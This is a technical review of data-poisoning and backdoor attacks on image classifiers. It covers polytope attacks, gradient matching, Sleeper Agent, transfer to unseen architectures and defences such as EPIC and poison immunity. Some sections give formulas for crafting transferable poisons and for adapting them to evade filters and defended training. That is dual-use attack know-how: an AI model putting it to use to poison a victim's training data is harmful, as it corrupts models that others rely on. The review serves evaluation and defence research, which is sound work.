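Another approach, taken in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024), is to start from supervised poisons and strengthen the augmentation used in crafting. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, one version of this approach limited the best of the six algorithms to 48.61% accuracy. But Wang and colleagues also found that the strongest poisons against supervised learning were not the strongest against contrastive learning. On VGG-19, one version of their attack left supervised victims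 with 10.7% accuracy and contrastive victims with 41.7%, while another left them with 43.5% and 18.0%, respectively.

All these attacks depend heavily on altering every image. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy recovers sharply as soon as part of the training set is clean, as it does for earlier attacks of this kind. Gradient matching needs far fewer poisons, but it may be less suited to contrastive victims because it aligns gradients of a loss that uses labels, and a contrastive victim computes no such gradient until it trains the final classifier. These experiments do not test whether targeted poisons would survive the earlier training stage, which uses no labels.

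## How much is lost on an unseen architecture, and what do mixed ensembles recover?

Poisons lose far more of their effect on an unseen architecture than they usually do when the learning rate or batch size changes. Souri and colleagues crafted backdoor poisons on one ResNet-18. Compared with poisons crafted on the victim's own architecture, these succeeded about 44 percentage points less often on MobileNet-V2 victims and 43 points less often on VGG11 victims. Attackers can reduce this loss by crafting on a mixed ensemble, which contains surrogates of several architectures. Mixed ensembles that left out the victim's architecture recovered about a third of the loss on MobileNet-V2 and half of it on VGG11. Ensembles that included it recovered much more, but then the architecture is no longer unseen. These results are from 2021, and the related experiments below are from 2019 and 2020.

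### Surrounding the target in feature space

The convex polytope attack of 2019 already used mixed ensembles against victims that fine-tune a pretrained network. It was meant to improve on feature collision, which optimizes every poison to have the same features as the target. With several surrogates, feature collision requires each poison to match the target in several feature spaces at once, which is hard to do with small changes. The convex polytope attack only requires the poisons to surround the target in those spaces.

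*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* justifies this with a short proof. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Then any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" must label the target "ship" too. If the target's features are not such an average, some linear classifier can label the poisons "ship" and the target something else. The attacker therefore minimizes

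$$\frac12\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\big\|f_s(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(s)}f_s(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_s(x^t)\|^2}\qquad\text{with}\quad c_j^{(s)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(s)}=1$$

Here $f_s$ maps an input to surrogate $s$'s features, $p_j$ is the $j$-th of $k$ poisons, and $c_j^{(s)}$ is that poison's weight on surrogate $s$. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie in a different place among the poisons in each network's feature space. Dividing by the length of the target's feature vector prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

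The main test used 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. To make victims label a particular frog "ship", the attacker added five poisoned ship images, with a perturbation bound of about 25, to 500 CIFAR-10 fine-tuning images. The test covered 50 frogs and eight victim architectures, two of which (ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) were unseen. When the victims retrained only their last layer, the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of them. Feature collision with the same ensemble did not succeed more than 50% of the time on any victim.

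Victims that retrained all their layers were harder to attack. Poisons fitted only to the last layer's features almost never worked, and they never succeeded on ResNet-50 even though it was in the ensemble. They did best on ResNet-18, an unseen network. When the attacker surrounded the target at several depths of each surrogate, success rose above 60% on all four architectures in that ensemble. Success remained very low on GoogLeNet, an unseen network whose design differs more from the surrogates.

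Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a weakness in this objective. The loss is zero once the target lies anywhere among the poisons, even near the edge, so the attacker has no reason to move it farther in. Suppose the target has features (2, 2) and two poisons have features (1.9, 2) and (6, 2). The target lies between them, but if its first feature were 1.8 on another network, it would lie outside. With poisons at (0, 2) and (4, 2), the target would still lie between them after the same shift. The bullseye polytope attack aims for the second arrangement by fixing every weight at $1/k$, which puts the target at the poisons' average.

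In experiments with the same frogs and ships, this raised average success by 18.25 points over convex polytope when victims retrained all their layers. The gain grew to 26.75 points when Aghakhani and colleagues also averaged over three draws of dropout, which switches off random parts of a surrogate at each step, giving some of the variety of a larger ensemble. On three of the four unseen architectures, the gains were about 18 points without dropout and 24 with it, but GoogLeNet was again resistant. Gains were smaller when victims retrained only the last layer, at 7 to 8 points with dropout averaging.

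Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights to check whether centring the target was responsible. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially on unseen architectures, which supports their explanation. Training data also mattered. When the surrogates and the victim's pretrained network had learned from entirely different images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, even when just the last layer was retrained.

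All these tests used one pair of classes and victims that started from pretrained weights. Neither attack has worked well on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, although the bullseye objective often succeeded on a small six-layer network. In the 2020 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, convex polytope succeeded at most 1% of the time on each of three architectures. The relevant evidence for victims trained from scratch comes from gradient matching with ensembles.

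### Why copies and mixtures do different things

For gradient matching, the ensemble version of the objective averages the alignment losses of the $S$ surrogates:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathcal{B}_s(\Delta,\theta_s)$$

Each $\mathcal{B}_s$ compares two gradients within the same network, so an ensemble can mix a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 even though they have different numbers of weights. Each surrogate yields a single number, whose derivative with respect to the poisons has one entry per pixel, so the attacker can average the derivatives across surrogates.

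A simple model shows why the choice of surrogates matters. Suppose that the effect of changing one pixel has three parts: one common to all networks, one specific to the architecture, and one specific to the random seed. Let the architecture part have variance $\sigma_A^2$ and the seed part variance $\sigma_R^2$, and let the ensemble contain $n$ copies each of $A$ architectures, so that $S=An$. If the parts are independent, the average contains the common part plus unwanted variation with variance

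$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{An}$$

If the architecture and the seed each contribute a variance of 4, a single surrogate has a total variance of 8. Four copies of one architecture reduce the total to 4 + 1 = 5, but further copies can't bring it below 4 because they average out only the seed variance. An ensemble of the same size, with two copies each of two architectures, reduces the total to 2 + 1 = 3.

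If the victim has the same architecture as all the surrogates, the architecture part is useful to the attacker, and adding other architectures dilutes it. The model also treats architectures as independent random draws, which they are not. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18 and presumably resembles it more than VGG11 does. Poisons crafted on an ensemble may therefore transfer well to some unseen architectures and poorly to others.

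### Targeted poisons on three architectures

Geiping and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble in 2020 on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 8. The first row repeats the single-surrogate rates. All figures are percentages of 100 trials.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
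| Four ResNet-18 | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49 | 38 | 35 |

Using four copies of ResNet-18 instead of one raised success on ResNet-18 victims by 10 points but changed success on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 victims by only one point each. The transfer gap widened from 9 to 18 points on MobileNet-V2 and from 37 to 48 on VGG11. The simple model predicts this, but the 10-point rise could be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points if the trials are independent.

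The mixed ensemble raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%, an increase of about five times the standard error of the difference. The gaps between ResNet-18 and the other two victims were 11 points for MobileNet-V2 and 14 for VGG11. The ensemble contained two networks of every victim architecture, so only the victims' random seeds were new. The last row therefore shows that an attacker who knows the victim will use one of three architectures can craft a single set of poisons that works on all three, but it does not show transfer to an unseen architecture.

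The ResNet-18 surrogates test transfer to an unseen VGG11, but the benchmark results include no mixed ensemble without VGG11, so we can't tell whether mixing architectures helps in that case. They also include no poisons crafted on VGG11 alone, so we can't tell whether 35% is close to the most this attack could achieve on VGG11. On MobileNet-V2, adding two matching surrogates raised success by only one or two points. Either the ResNet-18 poisons already did nearly as well there as the attack can, or diluting the ensemble with VGG11 offset the benefit of the matching surrogates.

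Geiping and colleagues also crafted poisons on single ImageNet networks and tested them on other common architectures, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16. They report that the poisons could work on architectures not used for crafting. This tests unseen victims, but each average comes from ten runs, so its standard error could be as large as 16 points. The results show that transfer happens on ImageNet, but they are too imprecise to rank the architectures.

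### Backdoor poisons with and without the victim's architecture

Souri and colleagues' 2021 experiments come closer to answering the question because they include mixed ensembles without the victim's architecture. They also include poisons crafted on each victim's own architecture. The experiments again used CIFAR-10 and a 1% budget, but with a bound of 16. T is again the retraining factor.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
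|---|---|---|---|
| One of the victim's architecture, T = 4 | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18, T = 4 | (matching, as above) | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Four, from the two architectures other than the victim's, T = 0 | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six, including the victim's architecture, T = 0 | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Some of the printed averages do not match the individual rates. For example, the two rates for poisons from one ResNet-18 average 30.53%, not the printed 29.86%. The four rows are also not all averages over the same victims. The gaps below therefore come from the individual rates.

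Mixed ensembles without the victim's architecture reduce the loss from 43.8 points with a single ResNet-18 to 30.5 on MobileNet-V2, and from 43.2 to 19.9 on VGG11. Souri and colleagues give no standard errors for the mismatched tests, but those for matching surrogates are between 5 and 6 points. If the mismatched tests have similar errors, the 23-point gain on VGG11 is nearly three times its standard error, while the 13-point gain on MobileNet-V2 is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

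Including the victim's architecture raised success by another 5 points on ResNet-18, 25 on MobileNet-V2 (from 42% to 67%) and 30 on VGG11. Part of this may come from using six surrogates instead of four, but the gains on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 are large enough to suggest that most of it comes from having the right architecture. An evaluation that calls an attack "black-box" therefore needs to state whether the ensemble included the victim's architecture.

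On VGG11, the ensemble of six even did 10 points better than a single matching surrogate, though this may be noise. Souri and colleagues used a different selection of class pairs when they compared Sleeper Agent with older backdoor attacks, and its rate on VGG11 victims was 86.60%, compared with 75.15% in the table. If they again crafted the poisons on matching surrogates, as seems likely, the choice of class pairs alone can move the rate by as much as the ensemble's apparent advantage.

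Targeted poisons crafted on ResNet-18 transferred fairly well to MobileNet-V2 and poorly to VGG11, whereas backdoor poisons lost about the same amount on both. A transfer gap measured between two architectures for one attack therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. The two experiments differed in the bound, the goal and the choice of images to poison, and any of these could explain the different results.

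### The missing combination of mixing and retraining

Souri and colleagues ran mixed ensembles only without retraining (T = 0), but the matching surrogates in the table used retraining (T = 4). The difference in their results therefore reflects both the change of architecture and the lack of retraining. Retraining added about 22 points when the surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18.

For ResNet-18 victims, the published results allow a fairer comparison. Souri and colleagues also tested ensembles made up only of ResNet-18, with and without retraining:

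| Number of ResNet-18 surrogates | T = 0 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.49% (± 6.13) | 85.27% (± 5.90) |
| 2 | 64.70% (± 5.65) | 87.40% (± 6.23) |
| 4 | 74.81% (± 4.10) | 88.45% (± 6.00) |

Without retraining, four surrogates from MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 reached 63.11% on ResNet-18 victims, about the same as one ResNet-18 surrogate. Four ResNet-18 surrogates, also without retraining, reached 74.81%, so the gap at equal ensemble size is about 12 points, compared with 22 in the main comparison. An ensemble of two MobileNet-V2 and two ResNet-34 networks reached 70.30%, but its 7-point advantage over the other mixed ensemble is within the noise. It is also a mild test of an unseen architecture, because ResNet-34 is so closely related to ResNet-18.

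The same comparison can't be made for MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, because the published results do not include matching surrogates without retraining (T = 0). If retraining helps about as much on these victims as on ResNet-18, much of their remaining loss comes from the lack of retraining rather than the architecture mismatch. Running the mixed ensembles with retraining (T = 4) would show whether it also recovers the loss on unseen architectures.

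The same table shows how much copies of one architecture help across random seeds. Going from one copy to four added about 11 points without retraining, or 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and only 3 points with retraining. Souri and colleagues call both gains significant, but the data support the first only modestly and the second almost not at all. Once the attacker retrains the surrogate, success on ResNet-18 is already high, so extra copies can add little. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching with larger ensembles benefited from more random restarts, so a fixed number of restarts may also understate how much extra copies can help.

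### Transfer depends on direction

Poisons can transfer better from one architecture to another than in the opposite direction. Souri and colleagues crafted backdoor poisons on VGG11 and reached 57.47% attack success on ResNet-18 victims, compared with 31.96% from ResNet-18 to VGG11. They ran this test to simulate an attacker whose surrogate is weaker than the victim's network. VGG11 was the better surrogate even though it is less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images (89.00% against 92.31%).

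Part of this 25.5-point difference comes from the victims, because ResNet-18 is also easier to poison with matching surrogates. Relative to each victim's matched rate, the loss is 27.8 points from VGG11 to ResNet-18 and 43.2 points in the other direction, a difference of about 15 points. This difference depends on four measured rates, and if each has a standard error of about 6 points, the standard error of the difference is about 12. The raw rates differ convincingly, but that is not enough to conclude that VGG11 is a better surrogate.

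Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with MetaPoison in 2020. Targeted poisons crafted on ResNet20 worked much better on VGG13 than poisons crafted on VGG13 worked on ResNet20. They suggest this is because their VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales the values passing through a network and may keep poisons from overfitting to the surrogate. They did not test this by adding batch normalization to VGG13 or removing it from ResNet20. Their conclusion that an attacker can simply craft on the strongest available architecture does not fit the later VGG11 result.

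The size of the transfer in the MetaPoison experiment is also surprising. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures, close to the 72% that Huang and colleagues report for ResNet20 victims in their main dog and bird test. This suggests almost no loss on unseen architectures, even though the attacker crafted on only one architecture at a time.

The result seems to contradict the 37-point gap that Geiping and colleagues found between ResNet-18 and VGG11, but the experiments differed. MetaPoison shifted the images' colours as well as adding fine pixel patterns, and networks with different architectures may respond more similarly to a colour shift. Its victims trained without augmentation or weight decay by default. It also used 24 surrogates at different stages of training, which may favour changes that work on networks in general. Without a test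 that removes these features one at a time, the MetaPoison result doesn't show that architecture is unimportant for other attacks.

### Google Cloud AutoML

Both 2020 papers also report tests on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training settings. Huang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 poisons crafted on ResNet20, training two models for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the models labelled the target "dog". With 20 models, a rate near 15% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

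Geiping and colleagues tested ImageNet poisons crafted on ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.1% and an unusually large bound of 32. In five training runs for a single target image, the intended wrong label was always among the model's five most likely labels, but it ranked first, their usual definition of success, in only one run. These runs share one target and one set of poisons, so they provide little evidence of how often the attack would work on other images.

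The two tests show that poisons can affect a model whose architecture the attacker does not know. They do not measure a transfer gap, because nobody outside Google knew how closely the service's architecture resembled the surrogates, and neither paper ran a matching surrogate for comparison. The results apply only to the service as it was in 2020.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

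All the victims with known architectures in these experiments are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Poisons are hard to transfer even to GoogLeNet, which is convolutional, and this suggests that transfer rates to a transformer could be lower than any of those above. But some poison patterns may affect both kinds of network, so the difference in design alone does not predict the size of the gap.

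The 2025 image-poisoning studies by Xu and colleagues and by Engstrom and colleagues used matching surrogates or two similar training recipes, so they do not change the figures for unseen architectures. The 2025 study of text classifiers tested transformers, but it used the surrogate to choose which texts to poison, not to compute small changes to them, so its results are only a rough guide for images.

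An undefended control is therefore especially important when testing a defence on a vision transformer with existing ResNet-18 poisons. Testing poisons crafted on a transformer as well would show how strong the attack could have been.

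## How well do transferred poisons work against defended victims?

In 2021 Souri and colleagues also tested their Sleeper Agent backdoor against nine defences. Several sharply reduced the attack's success, but the most effective ones also made the victim much less accurate. As in most published tests of defences, they crafted the poisons without accounting for the defence, so the attack may have failed partly because the surrogate no longer resembled the victim. Only a few experiments, from 2020 and 2021, let the attacker adapt to the defence. The figures below date from 2020 to 2022 and do not cover newer defences.

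### Sleeper Agent against nine defences

Two of the defences filter the training data. The victim trains a network on the poisoned data, uses its features to find and remove suspicious images, and trains a second network from scratch on the rest. Spectral signatures removes a preset number of images that stand out along the main directions in which the features vary. Activation clustering groups the images by their features and removes anomalous ones, without a preset number.

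Three other defenses change how the victim trains. Differentially private SGD limits the length of the gradients and adds random noise to them, so that a few images can't influence the weights very much. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Adversarial training alters the training images to raise the network's loss as much as possible (here by changing each pixel's value by at most 4), then trains on the altered images.

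The remaining four defenses try to detect or remove the backdoor itself. STRIP blends each incoming test image with other images and rejects it if the network's predictions vary too little. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags classes where the result is abnormal. Adversarial neuron pruning removes suspect neurons, and anti-backdoor learning tries to identify poisons early in training and make the network unlearn them.

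The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16 and, in the main tests, a budget of 1%. It includes standard errors where Souri and colleagues give them.

| Defence | Attack success | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% (± 5.90) | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% (± 10.10) | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% (± 5.38) | 72.38% |
| Noisy private training | 13.14% (± 4.49) | 70.00% |
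| Mixup | 69.75% (± 10.77) | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| STRIP | 62.68% (± 4.90) | 92.23% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.27% (± 5.90) | 92.31% |
| Neuron pruning, mildest setting | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Neuron pruning, strongest setting | 3.35% | 16.56% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 5 unlearning epochs | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 unlearning epochs | 59.51% | 64.55% |

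(The accuracy of 92.31% belongs to a network trained on clean data. Undefended networks trained on the poisons reached 92.16%.)

No defence brought the attack's success rate below 60% while keeping accuracy above 90%. Spectral signatures reduced the success rate by 48 points, about four times the standard error, with accuracy close to 90%. Mixup reduced it by 15.5 points, which could be chance because the standard error is about 12 points. Neural Cleanse never flagged the backdoored class.

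A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of security when the victim is inaccurate. With the strongest pruning, the network classifies only 16.56% of images correctly, against 10% for random guessing, so an attack success rate of 3.35% does not show that it is secure. Noisy private training leaves the victim wrong on 30% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the victim would give about 3% of images the attacker's label even without poisons.

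Souri and colleagues used ResNet-18 for both the surrogate and the victim in these tests. When testing the filters, they crafted the poisons "as usual", and they describe no adaptation to the other defences. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the victim's architecture but does not adapt the poisons to the defence.

### The verdict depends on the victim's training

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, retested several of these defences on gradient-matching poisons. They used the 100 ready-made CIFAR-10 datasets from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 8. The victims were again ResNet-18, like the surrogate, and trained for either 40 epochs, to accommodate slower defences, or the 200 that the benchmark prescribes. EPIC is Yang and colleagues' own defence, here in its mildest setting.

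| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.13% | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 11% | 90.88% |
| Noisy private training | 2% | 70.34% | 2% | 80.71% |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.92% | 2.3% | 92.50% |

Training undefended victims for 40 epochs instead of 200 lowered attack success by 20 points, about three times the standard error. Anyone who compared a defended victim trained for 40 epochs with an undefended one trained for 200 would wrongly attribute that drop to the defence.

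The training schedule also changes how effective a defence appears. Spectral signatures reduced attack success by 8 points in the short schedule, which could be chance, and by 35 points in the long one, which is about six times the standard error. Activation clustering lowered the victim's accuracy by 4 points with 200 epochs, compared with 20 points in the Sleeper Agent test. Noisy private training recovered about 10 points of accuracy when victims trained for longer, without any rise in attack success, so some of its reported accuracy loss comes from short training.

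In 2020, Geiping and colleagues concluded in *Witches' Brew* that filters hardly work against gradient matching. They tested an outlier filter on six sets of poisons with a bound of 16 and a budget of 4%, which is 2,000 images, or 40% of one CIFAR-10 class. When the filter removed 500 images from that class, it caught 248 poisons on average, while random removal would have caught 200. When it removed 1,000 images, it caught 467, compared with 400 at random. The researchers attribute the filter's weak performance to the poisons being distributed like clean images in feature space.

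This is consistent with the later success of spectral signatures, because poisons that make up 40% of a class are hardly outliers in it. The filters may also differ, and the number of poisons removed does not reliably measure protection. Yang and colleagues tested different combinations of poisons to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed by itself. In one set of 500 gradient-matching poisons, they found that only 8%, or about 40 images, were responsible for the attack. A filter could therefore stop the attack by removing the right few poisons, or fail after removing most of them.

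EPIC tries to find these effective poisons. After a warm-up period, it compares the gradients of all images in a class at regular intervals and selects a fraction of the images, such as 10%, as group centres. It assigns every other image to the centre with the most similar gradient, then discards any centre with no other images assigned to it. The idea is that an effective poison's gradient has to move away from those of its own class to match the target's, and that each poison's gradient takes a different path, so it ends up isolated. In support of this, Yang and colleagues found that EPIC removed most of the effective poisons, while discarding the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

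EPIC also reduced the success of other attacks. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 78.54% to 11.55% over 20 datasets, while the victims' accuracy fell from 94.42% to 88.28%. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 86% to 1% when victims retrained only the last layer of a known pretrained network. Against victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 40% to 0%, though this test used only ten datasets.

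Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence. But they did not test such an attacker, because their benchmark poisons predate EPIC and they made the others using standard methods. They say an adaptive attack would need poisons whose gradients stay close to each other so that none is isolated. They expect crafting such poisons to take a prohibitive amount of computation and perhaps be less effective, and leave open whether a better choice of images to poison could achieve it. The results are good evidence that EPIC stops existing poisons, but Yang and colleagues only predict that it would resist an attacker who knows about it.

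### Adapting the attack to the defence

How an attacker should adapt depends on what the defence does. A filter looks for some kind of abnormality, so the attacker can try to craft poisons that look normal by that measure. If $A(\Delta)$ is the filter's anomaly score for the poisons, the attacker can minimize

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta^*)+\lambda\,A(\Delta)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the usual alignment loss and $\lambda$ sets how much evading the filter matters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, argue that attackers can turn any anomaly measure against its defence in this way. The poisons then have to satisfy two aims within the same perturbation bound, so evading the filter may weaken the attack.

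If the defence changes training, the attacker can train the surrogate in the same way. Ordinary gradient matching minimizes $\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta^*)$ at weights $\theta^*$ from standard training. The adaptive version minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_D)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \theta_D=\mathrm{Train}_D(\text{clean data})$$

where $\mathrm{Train}_D$ is training with the defence. The defended surrogate has its own random seed, so the attacker still doesn't know the victim's weights. But the gradients used for crafting now come from a network that has learned under the same restrictions as the victim.

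### Crafting under gradient noise

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues tested a simpler adaptation to noisy private training. They first crafted ordinary poisons and varied the amount of noise in the victim's training, with ResNet-18, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. Keeping attack success below 15% cost the victim more than 20 points of accuracy. They then assumed that the attacker knew the noise level and could add the same noise during crafting. If $p$ is the poisons' gradient, the adapted attack aligns the target's gradient with

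$$\tilde p=\frac{p}{\max(1,\|p\|)}+n$$

The fraction limits the gradient to a length of 1, as the victim's training does, and $n$ is random noise that the attacker redraws at every evaluation.

In the earlier example with two weights, the target's gradient was (3, 4) and the crafted poisons' gradient was (4, 3), for a cosine of 0.96. Clipping shortens the poisons' gradient to (0.8, 0.6) without changing the cosine. Adding noise of (0.5, −0.5) then lowers the cosine to 0.66, while noise of (−0.5, 0.5) lowers it only to 0.93. The attacker draws new noise at each step to look for poisons whose gradient stays aligned with the target's under many draws. Gradient length also matters once noise is added, because the same noise can change the direction of a short gradient more. Crafting should therefore favour longer gradients, up to the clipping limit.

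Geiping and colleagues call adding noise to the crafting gradient a good baseline counter-attack. It shows that the defense had worked partly because the attacker ignored the noise. In their description, however, the surrogate is still trained without noise. Training it with noise as well might make the attack stronger.

### Surrogates trained with the defence

The main test of fully defended surrogates comes from the 2021 paper by Geiping and colleagues, who propose a defence called poison immunity. It adapts adversarial training to poisoning by having the victim attack itself during training. For each batch, the victim does the following:

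1. The victim randomly assigns each image to a group of practice poisons or a group of practice targets. In the main tests, an image becomes a practice poison with a probability of 75%.
2. The victim chooses a wrong label for the targets, namely the label that is most common among the practice poisons.
3. The victim alters the practice poisons with a few steps of an existing poisoning attack (five steps for gradient matching), using the network's current weights.
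4. The victim trains on both groups with their original labels, so that the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

Geiping and colleagues found that the defence worked extremely well against attackers who used an ordinary surrogate. They didn't consider this strong evidence for the defence, because they expected most changes to training, such as new augmentations, learning rates or optimizer settings, to disrupt the attack too. The best attack they found used a surrogate retrained with exactly the same defence and settings as the victim. They also tried simulating the defence's alterations while crafting the poisons, but this made the optimization too difficult and weakened the attack. Imitating a defence more closely during crafting therefore doesn't always make an attack stronger, although adding the victim's noise had helped in *Witches' Brew*.

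The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for the adaptive attacks. The victim was trained against the same attack it later faced. Surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18 and used the same defence. In the fine-tuning and last-layer tests, the attacker also knew the exact pretrained weights.

| Attack | Victim's training | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90.00% (± 6.71) | 0.00% |
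| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning all layers | 80.00% (± 8.94) | 0.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100.00% | 10.00% (± 6.71) |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100.00% | 15.00% (± 7.98) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.59% (± 5.65) | 24.78% (± 6.82) |

The first row is the most relevant to poisons that must transfer to new weights. The defence stopped all 20 attacks and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, from 92.01% to 88.32%. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against undefended victims, so a weak attack cannot explain the result. With only 20 attempts, though, the true success rate against the defence could still be up to about 14%. The attack also used one random restart instead of the eight in *Witches' Brew*. A harder test would add the surrogate ensembles and periodic retraining that make poisons stronger against undefended victims.

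Poison immunity worked less well in a separate test with convex polytope, where the victim retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. The attack still succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 90% without the defence, though the standard error was 16 points. But training victims against gradient matching often protected them from other attacks too. It cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 0% when victims retrained only the last layer and to 8.33% when they fine-tuned all layers. It also cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate to 3.32%, compared with 24.78% when victims were trained against that attack itself.

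In one non-adaptive test in the paper, ready-made MetaPoison datasets succeeded 69.50% of the time on undefended victims and 10.00% on defended ones. This drop is weaker evidence that the defence works than the gradient-matching result, because the poisons were not crafted to counter the defence.

### From a failed attack to a working defence

Suppose an attack usually succeeds, but fails on a defended victim. To conclude that the defence works, an evaluator has to accept four premises:

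1. The same poisons succeed often enough on an undefended victim with the same architecture and schedule.
2. Chance and the defended victim's lower accuracy do not explain the drop in success.
3. The defence interferes with the attack itself, and does not simply make the victim's training unlike the surrogate's.
4. An attacker who knew about the defence could not restore the success by crafting the poisons differently.

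An undefended control tests the first premise, and Yang and colleagues show why it must use the same training schedule as the defended network. Testing the second premise requires enough trials and, ideally, an undefended network that is equally inaccurate, for instance because its training was stopped early. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether noisy private training stops an attack by limiting the poisons' influence or by leaving the network poorly trained.

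Even with both controls in place, surrogate mismatch can make an attack fail just as a working defence would. Sleeper Agent poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 31.96% of the time on undefended VGG11 victims, slightly below their 37.17% success rate on ResNet-18 victims protected by spectral signatures. VGG11 is not inherently resistant, since the attack works well once VGG11 is among the surrogates. If a defence works only by changing the victim's gradients, an attacker may be able to overcome it just as easily by adding defended surrogates.

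This explanation is more plausible for some defences than for others. Noisy private training, mixup, adversarial training and poison immunity all change how the network learns, as do the crops and flips that defeat most gradient-matching poisons crafted without them. But MetaPoison succeeded only slightly less often when Huang and colleagues changed the learning rate or batch size, so the claim that almost any change in training would defeat an unadapted attack seems too strong.

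Filters remove data but do not change the training method. Gradient matching still worked on ImageNet when half the training set was removed at random, so losing some data does not seem to create a serious mismatch between surrogate and victim. When a filter stops an attack, it is more likely because the filter removed important poisons. Whether the attacker could craft poisons that the filter would miss is an open question. STRIP and Neural Cleanse do not change training, so a mismatch cannot explain their results.

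### A two-by-two control

An evaluator can separate the effects of architecture mismatch and defence mismatch by crafting four sets of poisons for the same defended victim. Two sets use surrogates with the victim's architecture, and two use surrogates with a different one. Within each pair, the evaluator trains one surrogate with the defence and one without. Each architecture also needs its own undefended control.

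Let $u$ be the success rate on an undefended victim with matched architecture. Let $s_0$ be the rate on the defended victim when the surrogate ignored the defence, and $s_1$ the rate when the surrogate used it. The apparent effect of the defence then splits into two parts:

$$u-s_0=(u-s_1)+(s_1-s_0)$$

The first part is the protection that remains against an adapted attacker, and the second is the protection that came only from the mismatch. For Sleeper Agent and spectral signatures, $u$ is 85.27% and $s_0$ is 37.17%, so the apparent effect is 48 points. If poisons adapted to the filter reached, say, 70%, only 15 of those points would remain, and the other 33 would have come from the attacker's failure to adapt. If they reached no more than 37%, the whole effect would remain. The split is unknown because no published test here measures $s_1$ for this pair.

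The next table places published results in the four cells. Each entry gives the success rate without and with the defence.

| Surrogate architecture | Surrogate ignores the defence | Surrogate trained with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim's | Sleeper Agent, spectral signatures: 85.27% to 37.17%. Gradient matching, EPIC: 45% to 2.3%. Gradient matching, poison immunity (bound 8): 25% to 0% | Gradient matching, poison immunity (bound 16): 90% to 0% |
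| Different from the victim's | Empty | Empty |

"Empty" means that *Sleeper Agent*, *Witches' Brew*, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* and *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* give no clear result for the cell. Other papers may have filled it. The test that comes closest to filling an empty cell used ready-made MetaPoison datasets. Huang and colleagues crafted those poisons on other networks, and Geiping and colleagues describe the victims as ResNet-18. But the undefended victims reached only 86.11% accuracy, compared with 92.01% in the gradient-matching test, so their training or architecture may have differed. The noise-adapted attack in *Witches' Brew* falls between the two columns because it simulated the defence during crafting but used an undefended surrogate.

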